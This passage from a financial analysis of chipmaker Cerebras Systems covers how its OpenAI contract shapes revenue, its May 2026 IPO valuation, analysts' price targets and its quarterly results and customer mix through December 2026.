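| 2031 | $0 | $0 | $333 million | $308 million |
| **Total** | **$2,667 million** | **$2,461 million** | **$2,667 million** | **$2,461 million** |

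The delay moves $308 million of reported revenue from 2027 to 2031. Revenue from 2028 through 2030 and total revenue do not change, provided OpenAI does not use its right to terminate for late delivery. Cerebras's backlog at the end of 2027 would be $308 million higher than if it had delivered on time, because it would have done less of the work. A growing backlog can therefore reflect late deliveries as well as new orders.

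A delay to every stage would be much more serious. With steady deliveries, OpenAI's contract would bring in about $3.3 billion by the end of 2027, before the warrant deduction. If every stage slipped by six months, that would fall 44 percent, to about $1.9 billion. The drop is so large because the first two years contain little revenue even without a delay, and each delivery generates revenue for only a short time before that period ends.

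### The effect of contra-revenue

In the example, contra-revenue lowers reported revenue by nearly 8 percent but doesn't change the cash OpenAI pays. It also lowers gross margin, because the cost of running the machines stays the same. Cerebras would have to deduct the value of more shares if OpenAI became likely to take the optional capacity, but a higher share price would not increase the deduction.

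In the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras deducted $0.8 million from its OpenAI revenue, or about 4.5 percent of the amount before the deduction. That is a lower percentage than the example implies, but one quarter of small deliveries is too little to establish a normal rate.

Contra-revenue for all customers came to $2.1 million in the quarter, which leaves about $1.3 million for G42's first warrant. At the end of 2025, Cerebras expected to deduct $60.9 million from revenue for that warrant within a year, so most of the deduction was still to come. G42's second warrant added $149.4 million to deduct.

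### What limits the pace

Cerebras has more orders than it can fill. Each delivery needs data-centre space, chips and money at the same time, and a shortage of any one can delay it.

Space was tight enough in 2025 that Cerebras relied heavily on leases of less than a year, which accounted for $75.3 million of its $109.4 million in lease costs. In the first half of 2026 it made much longer commitments, signing leases with about $3.9 billion of minimum payments, including $2.2 billion over ten years for a site in Canada. Rent for that site will average $220 million a year once the lease begins, so a six-month wait for machines or power could cost about $110 million, with no customer revenue to cover it. Even without delays, a four-year OpenAI stage would pay for less than half of a ten-year lease.

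Chip supply is harder to judge from the accounts. Cerebras had $63.6 million of inventory at the end of 2025, down from $174.5 million a year earlier, because it had sold machines and moved others into its own data centres. It therefore had to build most of the machines for OpenAI from new wafers and components, which it buys without guaranteed volumes. Some parts come from a single supplier, so one shortage could delay machines that are otherwise finished.

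The listing eased the capital constraint more than any other limit on delivery. At 2025's gross margin of 39 percent, the direct cost of delivering the $24.6 billion backlog would be about $15 billion. It could be higher, since Cerebras expects start-up costs, reimbursements and contra-revenue to push its margin well below recent levels in the near term. Cerebras raised $2.0 billion in January 2026 from OpenAI's loan and a private share sale, and the listing brought in about $6.2 billion after fees, including the sale of extra shares to the banks. This money should pay for many of the early machines, and OpenAI's payments can help fund later stages if the first ones start on time.

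Demand still affects the schedule, which Cerebras warns could shift with "changes in timing of delivery at the customer's request". OpenAI might ask for later delivery if its own growth slowed. But stronger demand would not necessarily bring the revenue forward. If Cerebras had filled its available buildings and used all the wafers it could get, another large order would increase the backlog without adding to revenue in 2026 or 2027.

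## How investors and analysts weighed the risks at the May 2026 listing

Investors had to value Cerebras in May 2026, when most of its contracted revenue was still years away. The asking price rose by about half in nine days, and the shares gained another 68 percent on their first day of trading. The prospectus disclosed both the share of revenue from UAE customers and the reliance on OpenAI, so investors mainly disagreed about how much these mattered.

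### From $115 to $311 a share

On 4 May Cerebras began marketing 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each. It increased the offer to 30 million shares at $150 to $160 on 11 May and priced them at $185 two days later (Renaissance Capital, *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems prices upsized IPO at $185*, 2026). The sale raised $5.55 billion before fees. Cerebras (2026) announced that the banks then used their option to buy 4.5 million more shares, which brought the total to about $6.38 billion.

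Quartz (2026) reported orders for more than 20 times the shares on offer. That equals over 600 million shares, in a company that would have only about 215 million. The figure exaggerates real demand because funds often ask for more than they want in a popular offering, expecting to receive a fraction of it. It is also weak evidence of demand at $185, since EnterpriseAM's *2026’s largest US tech IPO has Abu Dhabi's AI thesis riding on* (2026) gave the same multiple before Cerebras had raised its first price range.

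Cerebras's shares opened at $350 on 14 May and reached $385 before closing at $311.07. The company had sold 34.5 million shares at $185 each, and at the closing price they were worth $4.3 billion more. It could probably have charged more than $185, though not necessarily $311 for all of them.

Press reports valued Cerebras very differently at the same share price. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year's Biggest IPO* (2026) put it at $67 billion after the first day, while Stocktwits' *CBRS Stock Surges 68% On Nasdaq Debut* put it at about $95 billion. The lower figure covers the 215.1 million shares that Cerebras expected to have outstanding. The higher one is "fully diluted", meaning it also counts shares the company may have to issue later, mainly for employees' stock awards and OpenAI's warrant. The total rises to about 308 million shares with the stock options, share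 awards, warrants and newly issued shares that the final prospectus leaves out of its count, not including those reserved for future employee plans.

The table shows both measures, with multiples of the $510.0 million of revenue for 2025 in brackets.

| Date and share price | Outstanding shares only | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May, middle of first range: $120 | $25.6 billion (50) | $35.7 billion (70) |
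| 11 May, top of second range: $160 | $34.4 billion (67) | $48.8 billion (96) |
| 13 May, final price: $185 | $39.8 billion (78) | $56.4 billion (111) |
| 14 May, first close: $311.07 | $66.9 billion (131) | about $95 billion (186) |

The Next Web's *Cerebras raises $5.55bn in the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* (2026) exaggerated the rise in Cerebras's value by comparing $26.6 billion in April with $56.4 billion at pricing. The April figure matches the outstanding shares at $125 each, while the figure at pricing is fully diluted. On either measure alone, the value rose by about half.

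Cerebras's lowest multiple at the final price was 78 times revenue, far above the 20 to 25 times that Futurum Group gave for Nvidia in April. For investors who expected Cerebras to lose its Abu Dhabi customers, the multiple was about 560, based on the $71 million of revenue from everyone else. Buyers were paying almost entirely for revenue that Cerebras had not yet earned.

### How much the UAE share still mattered

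Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026) listed customer concentration among the deal's flaws but concluded that "none of that really mattered" to buyers excited about AI. In April, Brendan Burke, Futurum Group's research director for semiconductors, had described Cerebras as effectively a "captive hardware supplier" to one government's AI programme and warned that export controls or a change in Abu Dhabi's spending could wipe out much of its revenue overnight.

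Dimitri Zabelin, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argued that the UAE connection had become an advantage. In Ubirata Online's *Why AI Chip Designer Cerebras Is 2026’s Hottest IPO Yet* (2026), Zabelin said countries were finishing the training of their national models and would now spend public money on hardware to run them. Zabelin described Cerebras as having become "a diversified infrastructure player".

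The prediction about demand is plausible, but a company that got 86 percent of its revenue from two related buyers was not "diversified". EnterpriseAM was more careful, noting that the OpenAI and Amazon agreements implied a more global mix that was "not yet visible in the financials". More government orders would reduce Cerebras's dependence on the UAE only if they came from other governments. Sacra's *Cerebras* lists a memorandum with Guyana for a data centre of up to 100 megawatts and a planned supercomputer in India, but G42 is a partner in the Indian project.

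A better answer to Burke is that the 86 percent was a share of past revenue. If the two Abu Dhabi institutions kept buying about $439 million a year, as in 2025, and Cerebras's revenue reached $6 billion in 2028, roughly what Morgan Stanley later forecast, their combined share would fall to about 7 percent. But this depends on the new revenue arriving, and most of it was due from OpenAI.

### Whether OpenAI solved the problem or replaced it

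The Next Web said the OpenAI contract had made investors comfortable with the G42 figures, but called the contract "another concentration of a different kind". Sacra similarly pointed out that OpenAI would be both Cerebras's main source of growth and a large shareholder.

A rough calculation suggests that Cerebras's sales would be less concentrated in 2028 and 2029 than in 2025, but that most would still come from one customer, OpenAI. Cerebras expected to book an average of $5.3 billion a year from its backlog in those two years, and OpenAI accounts for about four fifths of the backlog. At that share, OpenAI would provide about $4.2 billion a year, or 70 percent of revenue if the annual total were $6 billion. The concentration index would be about 0.50, compared with 0.74 in 2025 if MBZUAI and G42 count as one buyer.

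Feldman replied that demand for computing was "not speculative". He told Nolan and Goldman that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both had far more demand for their products than they had the computing capacity to meet. Burke argued that OpenAI's coding tools could use up the whole 750 megawatts within 18 to 24 months. If so, OpenAI would have good reason to take the optional capacity as well.

There was some evidence that customers would pay extra for speed. Matt Bryson, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, pointed out that fast output from Anthropic's Claude cost six times the standard price, according to Young and the Invested (2026). Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley also saw a premium for fast output, "at least for now".

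These arguments apply more to demand for AI computing in general than to demand for Cerebras machines. OpenAI could be short of capacity and still prefer another supplier when its contract came up for renewal. Nvidia had struck a $20 billion deal for technology from Groq, a chip company that also specialises in fast inference. Brian Colello, an analyst at Morningstar, told Ubirata Online that competition from Nvidia and its Groq unit was probably the greatest risk for investors, and that customer concentration was another. The two risks are connected, because OpenAI gains power over Cerebras as it gets other ways to run models quickly.

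Colello also called the OpenAI deal "critical to Cerebras' valuation" and said that OpenAI had made several large chip deals and would have to keep growing to justify them. Feldman's point about excess demand only partly answers this concern, because a company can have more users than it can serve and still struggle to pay for computing if those users bring in too little money.

Amazon could also broaden Cerebras's customer base. The brokerage Needham expected Cerebras's growth to accelerate if Amazon began taking large deliveries, Barchart reported. At the listing, however, Amazon's only firm commitment was its initial lease.

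### The accounting profit

Burke called the $237.8 million profit for 2025 an "accounting artifact" of the failed G42 share purchase. The criticism was correct, but it probably had little effect on the price. At $185 a share, the outstanding shares were worth 167 times that profit, which could not have justified the price even if it had come from selling computers. Cerebras's supporters based their case on the OpenAI contract, and the analysts who later set target prices used forecast sales or earnings for 2028 and 2029.

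Buyers at these prices had to believe that Cerebras could turn its growing adjusted loss into a large profit while moving from selling machines to running data centres.

### How much success the price assumed

In April, Burke wrote that Cerebras's $23 billion valuation assumed "near-flawless execution" of a change the company had never attempted. Private investors had set that valuation in February, when they paid about $89 a share. Buyers in the May offering paid more than twice the February price, and buyers at the first day's close paid three and a half times the February price.

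After the debut, Burke estimated in Futurum's *Cerebras’ $95B First Day Valuation Sizes Up the 2028 XPU Opportunity* that Cerebras would have revenue of about $5.5 billion in 2028. The $95 billion valuation was about 17 times that revenue, a multiple comparable to Nvidia's. (The article misprints the closing price as $331.07.) But revenue would have to grow to almost eleven times its 2025 level, and Burke noted that Cerebras had not yet proven it could win market share beyond a single main customer.

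The technology analyst Gil Luria valued Cerebras at about $25 billion, or $115 a share, Parameter reported. That was 38 percent below the offer price. He based his estimate mainly on Cerebras's backlog, most of which comes from a contract that OpenAI can cancel if Cerebras delivers late.

Luria's figure, though well below the market price, still assumes considerable success. At 2025's gross margin of 39 percent, the whole $24.6 billion backlog would yield about $9.6 billion of gross profit over many years, before research, salaries and other operating costs. Even after subtracting the $5.4 billion in cash the sale raised, Cerebras's $39.8 billion value at the offer price was more than three times that gross profit. Investors were therefore paying mostly for business that Cerebras had not yet signed.

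Several investors who had backed Cerebras before the listing defended its prospects in Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*. David Yakobovitch of DataPower Capital called Cerebras the only sizable independent American alternative to Nvidia. Alvaro Filpo of Fabrica Ventures gave a more useful answer to doubts about execution. He thought the company's early strategy of selling expensive machines had been wrong, and that it had corrected the mistake by selling tokens through the cloud. The shift is evidence that Cerebras can change its strategy, but not that it can build hundreds of megawatts of capacity on schedule.

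Filpo and Eric Vishria of Benchmark, which first invested in 2016, said they had sold no shares in the offering. This is weak evidence of confidence, because Cerebras itself issued every share in the sale. Benchmark also had a large financial interest in Cerebras's reputation, since its $268 million investment was worth $5.5 billion at the close of the first day of trading, according to Axios.

### What the underwriters' analysts forecast

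Banks that sell an offering must wait before publishing research on it, and for Cerebras the wait was 25 days. *Cerebras shares climb as Wall Street brokerages back AI chip strategy* (Cherian, 2026) reported that at least nine firms began coverage when the wait ended on 8 June. All nine recommended the shares, and Craig-Hallum joined them a day later.

All ten firms had helped sell the shares, though Barchart identified only four of the nine as bookrunners, the banks that manage an offering and collect its orders. Cerebras (2026) named Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS as lead bookrunners, Mizuho and TD Cowen as bookrunners, and Needham, Craig-Hallum, Wedbush and Rosenblatt among the co-managers, which have a smaller role. The underwriters as a group earned about $150 million from the sale. Their analysts may have believed what they wrote, but their ten favourable opinions were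 not independent judgements, because they all worked for firms that had sold the shares.

The table lists the main published price targets, which are estimates of the share price a year ahead. The shares closed at $201.01 on the last trading day before analysts began coverage.

| Firm and analyst | Target | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley (Joseph Moore) | $250 | 46 times 2028 earnings of $5.44 a share |
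| Wedbush (Matt Bryson) | $270 | 40 times 2028 earnings of $6.03 a share, plus $28 a share of net cash |
| UBS (Timothy Arcuri) | $300 | 10 times 2029 revenue of $11 billion |
| Needham | $300 | Growth from OpenAI's orders and Amazon's possible ones |
| Craig-Hallum | $325 | Cerebras's lead in inference hardware |
| Citigroup (Atif Malik) | $340 | 40 to 50 percent of a $130 billion market for fast inference |

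Analysts' average price target was about $284 on the first day of coverage, below the $311.07 at which the shares closed on their first day of trading. Even most of the underwriters expected the shares to be worth less in a year than buyers had paid that first afternoon.

*This New AI Stock Is Down 35% Since IPO* (Paul, 2026) reports that Moore expected existing contracts to support about $6 billion of revenue in 2028. Sacra gives Morgan Stanley's forecast for that year as $8 billion, which may include new contracts or reflect a later revision. With roughly 300 million shares, earnings of $5.44 a share would mean a profit of about $1.6 billion, which is about 27 percent of the lower revenue figure and 20 percent of the higher one. Wedbush's forecast of 137 percent average annual growth over three years implies revenue of about $6.8 billion by 2028.

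UBS's forecast requires Cerebras to win much more business beyond its backlog. Cerebras scheduled $10.6 billion of backlog revenue for 2028 and 2029 combined, and UBS forecast more than that for 2029 alone. UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri called the assumptions about OpenAI's rollout conservative and treated Amazon as a possible addition. But UBS assumed revenue of $30 billion to $35 billion per gigawatt, while OpenAI's $20 billion contract for 750 megawatts works out at about $27 billion per gigawatt. Data-centre reimbursements might explain part of the gap.

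Citigroup's figures are harder to reconcile with the rest. If the $130 billion is annual spending, the share Citigroup predicts for Cerebras would give the company $52 billion to $65 billion in revenue a year, at least 100 times its 2025 total.

Valuing Cerebras on forecasts for 2028 or 2029 makes the UAE share look unimportant, because Abu Dhabi would account for a small part of sales that large. It also makes the valuation depend more on OpenAI. Bryson counted the large customers as a strength, regarding the commitments from OpenAI and Amazon as the best proof that the technology was valuable. Both companies are able to judge the technology, but Cerebras also offered them warrants, so their orders do not reflect only the quality of its machines.

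Arcuri emphasised that OpenAI had paid in advance. The prepayment reduces the risk that Cerebras runs out of money while building, but it does not protect the later revenue on which UBS based its target. The Miami Herald's *Morgan Stanley sets first-ever Cerebras stock price target* was more cautious than the analysts it covered, and warned that a substantial part of the backlog came from one customer.

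If Cerebras delivered OpenAI's capacity at a steady pace from 2026 to 2028, but six months late, it would have an average of 500 megawatts running in 2028 instead of 625, or 20 percent less. If earnings also fell 20 percent, to $4.82 a share, Wedbush's formula would give about $221 instead of $270. Earnings would probably fall further, because rent and other fixed costs would not shrink with revenue.

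### The comparison with CoreWeave

CoreWeave, which rents out computers built on Nvidia chips, was similarly dependent on a few customers when it listed in March 2025. Microsoft supplied about 60 percent of its 2024 revenue, and Microsoft and Nvidia together more than 75 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Contrary Research noted that CoreWeave's customer concentration had increased before the listing, when most companies try to reduce it. Like Cerebras, CoreWeave had a new OpenAI contract to show investors, worth $11.9 billion over five years.

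| | CoreWeave, March 2025 | Cerebras, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the previous year | $1.9 billion | $510.0 million |
| Largest customer's share | about 60% | 62% |
| Two largest customers' share | over 75% | 86% |
| Money raised, before any extra shares | $1.5 billion | $5.55 billion |
| Fully diluted value | $23 billion | $56.4 billion |
| Value as a multiple of revenue | 12 | 111 |

By mid-May 2026 CoreWeave's shares had risen 162 percent from their offer price, Ubirata Online reported, even though Microsoft, its main customer, had reportedly begun to cut back before CoreWeave listed. Shareholders can therefore profit from a company that relies on one customer, but much of CoreWeave's gain may have come from the boom in AI hardware. Morningstar's index of US semiconductor companies rose 124 percent in the 12 months before Cerebras listed.

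The comparison with CoreWeave is also less encouraging for Cerebras than it first appears. CoreWeave's investors paid about a ninth as much for each dollar of revenue, which left far more room for disappointing results. CoreWeave also rents out chips that most AI developers already use, so it could probably replace its main customer more easily than Cerebras could.

Figma, which makes design software, also drew huge demand at its 2025 offering, but by May 2026 its shares had fallen by more than 80 percent, according to Morningstar. Although its case had nothing to do with customer concentration, it shows the risk of relying on first-day excitement.

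### Why the high price is weak evidence about risk

The 34.5 million shares in the offering were about 16 percent of those outstanding, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price for the whole company. The Next Web considered the small supply one reason the valuation had risen so quickly. Sceptics had less influence on the price, because betting against a share normally means borrowing it first, and few shares were available to borrow.

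Almost immediately after the listing, on 15 May, about 30 million more shares became free to trade, Axios reported, which nearly doubled the number available. The shares fell at the opening that day. Futurum took the fall as a sign of doubt about wafer-scale technology, but the extra shares explain it at least as well.

Demand for shares in AI hardware companies was also unusually strong. Cherian reported that by 8 June an index of semiconductor shares had risen 60 percent that quarter and was heading for its best quarter since early 2000. Some buyers were choosing among chip companies and had no particular view about Abu Dhabi or OpenAI. On the first day, for example, funds run by Cathie Wood's ARK bought 105,616 Cerebras shares while reducing their holdings in two other chipmakers. Nick Smith, an analyst at Renaissance Capital, thought Cerebras was "getting out while the going is good",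 before larger AI listings could overshadow it.

A share price also averages over very different outcomes. Suppose one investor thinks a share will be worth $400 if OpenAI takes all 2 gigawatts and other large customers follow, but only $40 if the OpenAI contract fails. If this investor sees a 40 percent chance of success, they would value the share at $184. Another investor, who expects $220 in the good case and the same $40 in the bad one, would have to see an 80 percent chance of success to reach the same value. Both might buy at about the offer price, although the first thinks the contract will probably fail.

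## Customer mix and share price after the listing, June to December 2026

Cerebras reported quarterly results three times between its listing and December 2026. Sales beat expectations each time, and the proportion of revenue from Abu Dhabi fell quickly. Even so, the stock closed at about $100 on 30 November, 46 percent below the $185 offer price.

### Revenue and customers by quarter

The table compares the three quarters of 2026 with the two previous years. Entries marked "est." are rough calculations, not company figures, because Cerebras's August results release has no breakdown by customer. Dollar amounts are in millions.

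| | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $290.3 | $510.0 | $193.4 | $180.1 | $210.8 |
| Hardware | $211.9 | $358.4 | $110.6 | $54.1 | $68.9 |
| Cloud and other services | $78.4 | $151.6 | $82.8 | $126.0 | $141.9 |
| **Share of revenue** | | | | | |
| MBZUAI | under 10% | 62% | 63% | no figure | no figure |
| G42 | 85% | 24% | 11% | no figure | no figure |
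| MBZUAI and G42 together | at least 85% | 86% | 74% | 40–55% (est.) | 40–55% (est.) |
| OpenAI | none | none | 9% | about 30% (est.) | about 30% (est.) |
| **Share of unpaid bills at period end** | | | | | |
| MBZUAI | under 10% | 78% | 41% | no figure | no figure |
| G42 | 91% | under 10% | 13% | no figure | no figure |
| Unnamed "Customer C" | under 10% | under 10% | 32% | no figure | no figure |

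Cerebras calls its two largest customers A and B in the first-quarter filing, but Customer A owed 78 percent of unpaid bills at the end of 2025, which matches MBZUAI. The university bought about $122 million of products and services in the quarter, and G42 bought about $21 million. Revenue from OpenAI was $16.9 million. Customer C may be OpenAI, since it owed 32 percent of the unpaid bills, or about $20 million, which is close to the quarter's revenue from OpenAI.

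The same filing shows how quickly MBZUAI replaced G42 in 2025. In the first quarter, G42 still accounted for 64 percent of Cerebras's revenue, or about $64 million, which was more than half of G42's purchases for the year. Its purchases then fell to an average of about $20 million a quarter and have stayed near that level. The drop came just after G42's order no longer had fixed volumes, which adds some support to the idea that Abu Dhabi moved one programme from G42 to MBZUAI.

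Two figures allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's share of Cerebras's revenue after March. OpenAI reimbursed $4.1 million of data-centre costs in the first quarter, about 25 percent of the revenue it supplied. It reimbursed $14.5 million in the second quarter, which would put revenue from OpenAI at about $60 million if the proportion held. Cerebras repays the $1.0 billion loan with credits against OpenAI's bills. The balance fell by $64.7 million in the second quarter, three times the first-quarter credit, which suggests revenue of about $51 million. Both estimates put OpenAI's share of second-quarter revenue at roughly 30 percent. Reimbursements of about $16 million in the third quarter suggest a similar share.

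The estimate for Abu Dhabi is less precise. The low end assumes that MBZUAI and G42 bought all the hardware and about $20 million of services a quarter, their minimum rate in 2025. The high end assumes that other customers besides OpenAI kept spending $33 million a quarter, as they did at the start of the year. If they spent more, the UAE share was lower.

On these figures, Cerebras's revenue had never been less concentrated. With MBZUAI and G42 counted as one buyer, the concentration index fell from 0.74 in 2025 to 0.56 in the first quarter of 2026 and then to about 0.3. At the end of June, Cerebras classed $736.0 million of the OpenAI loan as current, which suggests that it expected to credit at least that much of OpenAI's bills against the loan over the following year, more than its total revenue in 2025. OpenAI is therefore likely to become the largest customer by mid-2027, and the index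 will probably rise again as OpenAI's share of revenue grows.

### What core revenue adds and removes

Cerebras asks investors to judge it by "core revenue", which is revenue under accounting rules without the data-centre costs that OpenAI reimburses, and with the deductions for warrants given to customers added back. The third-quarter reimbursement below is the amount needed to reconcile the published totals. Columns may not add exactly because of rounding.

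| Millions of dollars | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue under accounting rules | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Remove reimbursed data-centre costs | –4.1 | –14.5 | –16.3 |
| Add back warrant deductions | +2.1 | +44.3 | +36.4 |
| **Core revenue** | **191.3** | **209.9** | **230.9** |
| Core growth on a year earlier | 92% | 103% | 70% |
| Growth under accounting rules | 94% | 74% | 55% |

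Leaving out the reimbursements is reasonable, because Cerebras makes almost no profit on them. Adding back the warrants is harder to defend, because they are part of what Cerebras paid to win its customers. Without that adjustment, revenue fell 7 percent between the first and second quarters.

The warrants had their largest effect on hardware. In the second quarter of 2026, Cerebras sold $82.1 million of machines before deductions and deducted $28.0 million for warrants, which used up almost all the accounting profit on hardware and left a gross profit of $1.0 million (Cerebras 2026). Nearly all of the $28.0 million must have come from G42's two warrants, because OpenAI was taking its capacity through the cloud and Amazon had received its warrant only that June.

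News reports also disagreed about the third quarter because they used different measures of revenue. 24/7 Wall St. compared revenue of $210.8 million with analysts' forecast of $214.7 million and reported a narrow miss. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, compared core revenue of $230.9 million with the same forecast and reported a clear beat. Wheatley's comparison is better, because Cerebras had forecast core revenue of $214 million to $216 million and analysts evidently followed the company's measure. Cerebras lost 67 cents a share, compared with the 14 cents analysts expected, but its loss included $155.1 million of stock pay, which analysts probably left out of their estimate.

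Cerebras forecast fourth-quarter core revenue of $310 million to $330 million, against the $271.2 million analysts had expected, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). That would be 34 to 43 percent more than in the third quarter. It would bring core revenue for 2026 to between $940 million and $960 million, about 14 percent above the $832 million analysts were forecasting in June, so those who were optimistic in May have been right about sales so far.

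### Whether Abu Dhabi kept buying

On the estimates above, MBZUAI and G42 together bought between about $305 million and $350 million in the first nine months of 2026, close to their 2025 rate of $439 million a year. Abu Dhabi revenue therefore did not drop suddenly, as Burke of Futurum Group had warned in April that it might. The two customers' share of Cerebras's revenue fell because OpenAI's purchases grew while theirs stayed roughly level.

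The two institutions spent about $143 million in the first quarter and probably around $100 million or less in each of the next two. Third-quarter hardware revenue was 29 percent lower than a year earlier, partly because of the warrant deductions.

Customer deposits are an early sign of new orders because Abu Dhabi customers have usually paid in advance. The balance fell from $368.4 million at the end of March to $242.7 million at the end of June, so Cerebras was evidently delivering against old prepayments faster than it was collecting new ones. In its August release, Cerebras named new cloud agreements with Cognition and Lovable, two companies that make AI coding tools, but listed no new order from MBZUAI or G42. However, the warrant G42 received in April suggests that some business continues.

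A slow decline in UAE orders would harm Cerebras less now than in 2025. It would also leave the company relying on OpenAI sooner.

### A shortage of buildings

The main bad news in Cerebras's first results as a public company, released on 23 June, was that it expected core gross margin to fall from 46.5 percent in the first quarter to between 36 and 38 percent in the second. This measure excludes stock pay and the items left out of core revenue. Dina (2026), in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*, quoted Feldman's explanation that "buildings are the limiting factor". The company had customers and could make machines, but it lacked enough powered data-centre space for them.

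Cerebras decided to rent its own systems back from an existing customer for the rest of 2026 so that it could meet contracted demand while it fitted out new sites. The arrangement reduced its gross margin by about five percentage points, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*.

Cerebras did not name that customer, but G42 is the most likely candidate. G42 and MBZUAI had bought most of the machines Cerebras had ever sold, and G42 kept its early ones in American data centres. If so, Cerebras relies on an Abu Dhabi customer for some of the capacity it needs to serve OpenAI, a link between the two dependences that nobody seems to have predicted in May. That would give G42 some bargaining power even as its share of revenue shrinks.

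Cerebras's core gross margin fell less than it had warned. The margin was 41 percent in the second quarter, and in August it raised its full-year forecast to between 41 and 43 percent. Margins under accounting rules were far lower, at 14 percent in the second quarter and 20 percent in the third, mostly because of warrants and stock pay.

A shortage of data center space still seems to have slowed the cloud business. Cloud revenue rose 52 percent between the first and second quarters but only 13 percent between the second and third. The large increase forecast for the fourth quarter presumably depends on new sites opening, more hardware sales, or both. Feldman told analysts in November that long waits for Nvidia's chips were creating a chance to sell hardware.

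By August, Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. If deliveries to OpenAI were spread evenly, OpenAI would need 500 megawatts by then, leaving about 100 for all other cloud customers combined. Cerebras planned to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026. Most of this expansion is for OpenAI, so it makes late delivery less likely but does not reduce Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI.

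### How far the new deals reduce reliance on OpenAI

Cerebras's backlog grew from $24.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $25.0 billion in March, $25.4 billion in June and about $26 billion in September. The company also booked roughly $580 million of revenue over those nine months, so it must have added new contracts, worth up to about $2.0 billion.

Even if none of the new business came from OpenAI, OpenAI's share of the backlog would have fallen only from 81 percent to about 76 percent, assuming its contract is worth $20 billion. Other customers would have to sign roughly another $14 billion in contracts to bring that share down to half.

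The expected timing hardly changed either. In March Cerebras planned to book 16 percent of the backlog over the next two years and 45 percent over the two after that, compared with 15 and 43 percent three months earlier. A slight rise was to be expected, because moving the two-year window forward by three months drops three months of small deliveries and adds three months of larger ones. In August the company said it planned to more than triple revenue in 2027. Based on the current forecast for 2026, that would mean over $2.8 billion, about what the original schedule required.

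Cerebras also signed agreements with several very large technology companies, and these could matter more than the backlog so far suggests:

| Deal | What Cerebras has disclosed | Effect on OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Definitive agreement in June; service due on Amazon's Bedrock platform in early 2027 | Not in the June backlog |
| Oracle | Agreement signed before November | No value published |
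| Microsoft | Announced 12 November; revenue from early 2027 | Too late for the September backlog |
| Nvidia | Joint engineering, announced 1 December | No order announced |

Amazon's June agreement replaced the March term sheet (MarketBeat 2026, transcript of the June analyst call). A tenth of Amazon's warrant vested when Cerebras issued it in June. The rest vests only as Amazon's payments pass set thresholds within five years. The backlog excluded Amazon, according to Zhitong Finance's summary of the August call.

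Cerebras gave few details of the Microsoft deal. Wheatley thought the small rise in the backlog did little to ease concerns that the recent deals were fairly small. But Feldman said the two companies had signed about a month before the announcement, which would be October, after the quarter had closed. The September backlog therefore doesn't include Microsoft's order. The backlog at the end of December will be a much better measure of the order's size, provided the contract includes a firm commitment lasting more than a year.

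The deal eases one worry about the exclusivity clause in the OpenAI agreement, which evidently allows Cerebras to sell to Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. But these customers may not be fully independent of OpenAI. If a cloud company bought Cerebras capacity mainly to run OpenAI's models for its own clients, its orders would still depend on how popular those models were.

OpenAI also began using Cerebras for more important work. In February it ran only Codex-Spark, a coding model, on Cerebras's machines. By August Cerebras was also serving GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, at 750 tokens a second. This is good evidence that OpenAI's demand is real, and it makes OpenAI harder to replace as a customer.

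### Why the shares fell from $311 to about $100

More than half of the decline came before Cerebras reported any results. The shares closed at $311.07 on their first day and at $201.01 on 5 June, three weeks later. They recovered only a little after the underwriters' analysts recommended them. Kansal (2026), in *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026*, put them 31 percent below their post-listing high on 18 June. Buyers had paid a very high price on the first day, and many more shares had since become free to trade. No news about Abu Dhabi or OpenAI explains a fall of that size.

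Cerebras's shares fell about 10 percent after the June results because investors reacted to its margins. Its revenue had nearly doubled, and it forecast $855 million to $865 million for the year, above the $824.8 million analysts expected. Customer risk contributed indirectly, because the company had accepted lower margins to deliver its backlog sooner, and most of that backlog was for OpenAI.

SiliconANGLE reported another sharp fall after the August results, again despite a higher forecast. By mid-October the shares had lost roughly half their peak value. They rose almost 18 percent in late trading on 12 November, when Cerebras announced its third-quarter results, a higher forecast and the Microsoft deal together. It isn't possible to say how much of that rise came from the Microsoft deal. The adjusted operating loss was also smaller than Cerebras had predicted, at 14 percent of revenue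 instead of about 24 percent.

The gain did not last. On 30 November the shares closed at about $99.56, a price that follows from the percentage gains reported the next day. At that price:

- Cerebras was worth about $22.6 billion, using the 226.5 million shares outstanding in June. Private investors had valued it at $23 billion in February.
- The shares were below the $115 that Gil Luria had estimated in May, when that looked like an extreme view, and at about a third of the $284 that the underwriters' analysts had set on average.
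- OpenAI's full warrant was worth about $3.3 billion, down from $6.2 billion at the listing price. Amazon's, which requires a payment of $100 a share, had no value if exercised that day.

Forecasts for Cerebras's 2026 sales rose on three occasions while its share price fell by two thirds. At the end of November, investors were paying about $24 for each dollar of expected 2026 revenue, down from about $80 on the first day of trading. Some of that drop reflects doubt about revenue after 2026, most of which is due from OpenAI, and some corrects the May price, but the share price alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

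Cerebras's dependence on UAE customers, which had dominated discussion of its 2024 prospectus, does not appear to have caused any of the large share price moves after the listing.

### Nvidia and OpenAI in December

On 1 December Nvidia and Cerebras announced a "multiyear strategic collaboration" at Nvidia's conference in Washington. Nvidia's GB300 machines will process each user's request, and Cerebras's CS-3 machines will generate the answer. Cerebras had already arranged a similar division of work with chips from Amazon and the chipmaker AMD. The companies disclosed no financial terms, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026).

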